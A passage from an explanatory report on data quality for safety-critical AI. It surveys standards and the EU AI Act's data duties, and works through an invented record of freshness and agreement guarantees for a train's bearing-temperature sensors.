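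Other documents apply to any industry. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, published version 4.0 of its Data Safety Guidance in February 2026. SCSC (2026) describes it as a process that complements existing safety management. Earlier versions list properties that data may have to keep, including integrity, completeness, timeliness and sequencing. Such a list can remind engineers of properties they would otherwise forget, such as sequencing. If a network fault delivered a bearing's temperature readings of 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75 °C in reverse order, every value and their average would be correct, but the bearing would seem to be cooling.

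ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. One part defines ways to measure quality, and others cover managing it. Japan AISI's *Data quality management guidebook* (2025), a free introduction from the country's AI Safety Institute, lists 24 data quality characteristics, from accuracy to timeliness, and has separate pages on the timing of sensor data and on the use of several sensors. The later edition, Japan AISI's *Data quality management guidebook* (2026), refers to ISO/IEC standards but states that following the guidebook does not guarantee conformity with any of them.

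Most of this advice concerns data sets. DIN, the German standards body, covers live operation in *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), which deals with performance declines not caused by an attacker.

A characteristic such as timeliness can be checked only once someone sets a numerical limit, for example 30 seconds. A general standard can't set that limit, because a 30-second delay is short for data from a bearing sensor and far too long for data from a car's camera. An organisation could therefore follow all these documents carefully and still choose a limit that is too loose.

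### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. It distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. Three of its articles deal directly with the data of high-risk systems.

- Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. They must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also deal with the origin of the data, their cleaning and labelling, and any gaps.
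- Article 13 covers the instructions for use. Where appropriate, these must include specifications for the input data.
- Article 26(4) covers live data. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must ensure that these are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For the invented train's archive, one such assumption is that each sensor measures the temperature of its bearing, not of the air beside it.

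Suppose a grid company uses a learned component to protect a transformer, and the law classes the component as high-risk. The provider's instructions require oil temperature readings no more than 30 seconds old. If the grid company owns the sensors and the network, it has a duty under Article 26(4). If another company supplies the readings, the grid company may control little of the input and so have a smaller duty. It would then need a contract with the supplier to get the same assurance.

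Article 26(4) of the EU AI Act requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but does not mention its accuracy or age. It is therefore debatable whether a reading from a stuck sensor breaches the article. Article 15 partly addresses this by requiring the system itself to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but six months of logs are not enough to compare one winter with the next.

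These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission (2025) proposed changes to the Act to reduce regulatory burdens, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

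Aircraft, cars and trains are in a separate part of the product list, and the three articles do not apply to them directly. Instead, lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write rules for each of these industries. NPA 2025-07 is the first result for aviation. Those requirements include Articles 10 and 13 but not Article 26(4), so a duty like the one in Article 26(4) for airlines or railways would have to come from their own industry's rules.

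| Text | Legal force in October 2026 | Data covered |
|---|---|---|
| US glucose-monitor rule | Binding for monitors in that class | Live |
| EASA concept paper | Advice | Both |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Both |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Both, with most detail on data sets |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary | Mainly training and test |
| Data Safety Guidance | Advice | Both |
| DIN's document on monitoring | Voluntary | Live |
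| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Training and test |
| AI Act, Article 13 | As for Article 10 | Mainly live |
| AI Act, Article 26(4) | As for Article 10 | Live |

A contract can make a voluntary text binding between two companies. For example, the train's operator could require the integrator to follow the Data Safety Guidance.

### A record for the bearing data

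None of these texts directly binds the developer of the hypothetical bearing predictor, but the developer can borrow the idea of a failure rate with a confidence limit from the glucose-monitor rule, and monitoring and recording from EASA's objectives. The record below covers the two guarantees for the bearing sensors, freshness and agreement. All its figures, roles and dates are invented.

| Field | Freshness | Agreement |
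|---|---|---|
| Source | Both temperature sensors on each bearing, and the network that carries their readings | The same sensors, with the two on each bearing from different production batches |
| Condition | Newest reading from each sensor at most 30 seconds old, and at least 54 of 60 readings in ten minutes | Ten-second averages within 1.5 °C, after correction for the pair's usual difference |
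| Failure rate | At most 1 window in 1,000 | At most 1 window in 1,000 |
| Check | Compare time stamps with the clock, count the readings and flag a violation within 10 seconds | Compare the averages and flag a violation within 20 seconds |
| Response | Disregard the predictor for that bearing, apply the 100 °C alarm to fresh readings and inform the driver. If neither sensor delivers, limit the speed | Disregard the predictor for that bearing, apply the 100 °C alarm to the higher reading and inform the driver |
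| Evidence | Violations in 2 of 6,480 time slots, and 300 tests with an unplugged sensor, all flagged in time | Violations in 5 of 6,480 time slots, and 300 tests with one sensor heated by 3 °C, all flagged in time |
| Owner | The integrator's head of data systems | The operator's head of maintenance |
| Date of review | 1 March 2027, or before any change to the network or its software | 1 March 2027, or before any change of sensor type, batch or mounting |

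The evidence comes from 30 days in January and 30 in July, because heat and cold may affect the network differently. As before, the record counts each day's 108 ten-minute slots instead of the separate windows, and a slot is violated if any of the 64 bearings violates the condition in it. This is cautious because the share of violated slots can't be lower than the share of violated windows.

The logs show two violations of the freshness guarantee in 6,480 slots. The 95% upper limit on the violation rate is therefore 0.097%, just below the permitted 0.1%, so the evidence just supports the guarantee. The agreement guarantee was violated five times in the same number of slots. Its observed rate of 0.08% is also below 0.1%, but the upper limit is 0.16%, so the evidence does not yet support that guarantee. If violations continued at the same rate, the operator would need about 500 days of logs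 to support it.

The operator could instead permit two violations in 1,000 windows, which the evidence already supports. In the earlier calculation for a single guarantee, this would raise the total from 30 to about 50 dangerous cases in a million, which only just meets the invented target. The third option is to find out what caused the five violations. If four of them came from one badly mounted sensor, the workshop could correct the mounting and start a new count. It should not delete the four from the old count, because another sensor may be loose too.

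Each owner is a role held by one person, so that flagged violations can be sent to a specific person. The two guarantees have different owners because the integrator can repair the network but can't instruct the operator's fitters on how to mount a sensor.

Changes, as well as scheduled dates, trigger a review. If a new batch of sensors read too low, as some of Abbott's did, a review on 1 March might come months too late. The record therefore calls for a review before the workshop fits a new batch. The batch numbers let the operator find every affected bearing, and placing sensors from different batches on the same bearing can help the agreement check expose a faulty batch.
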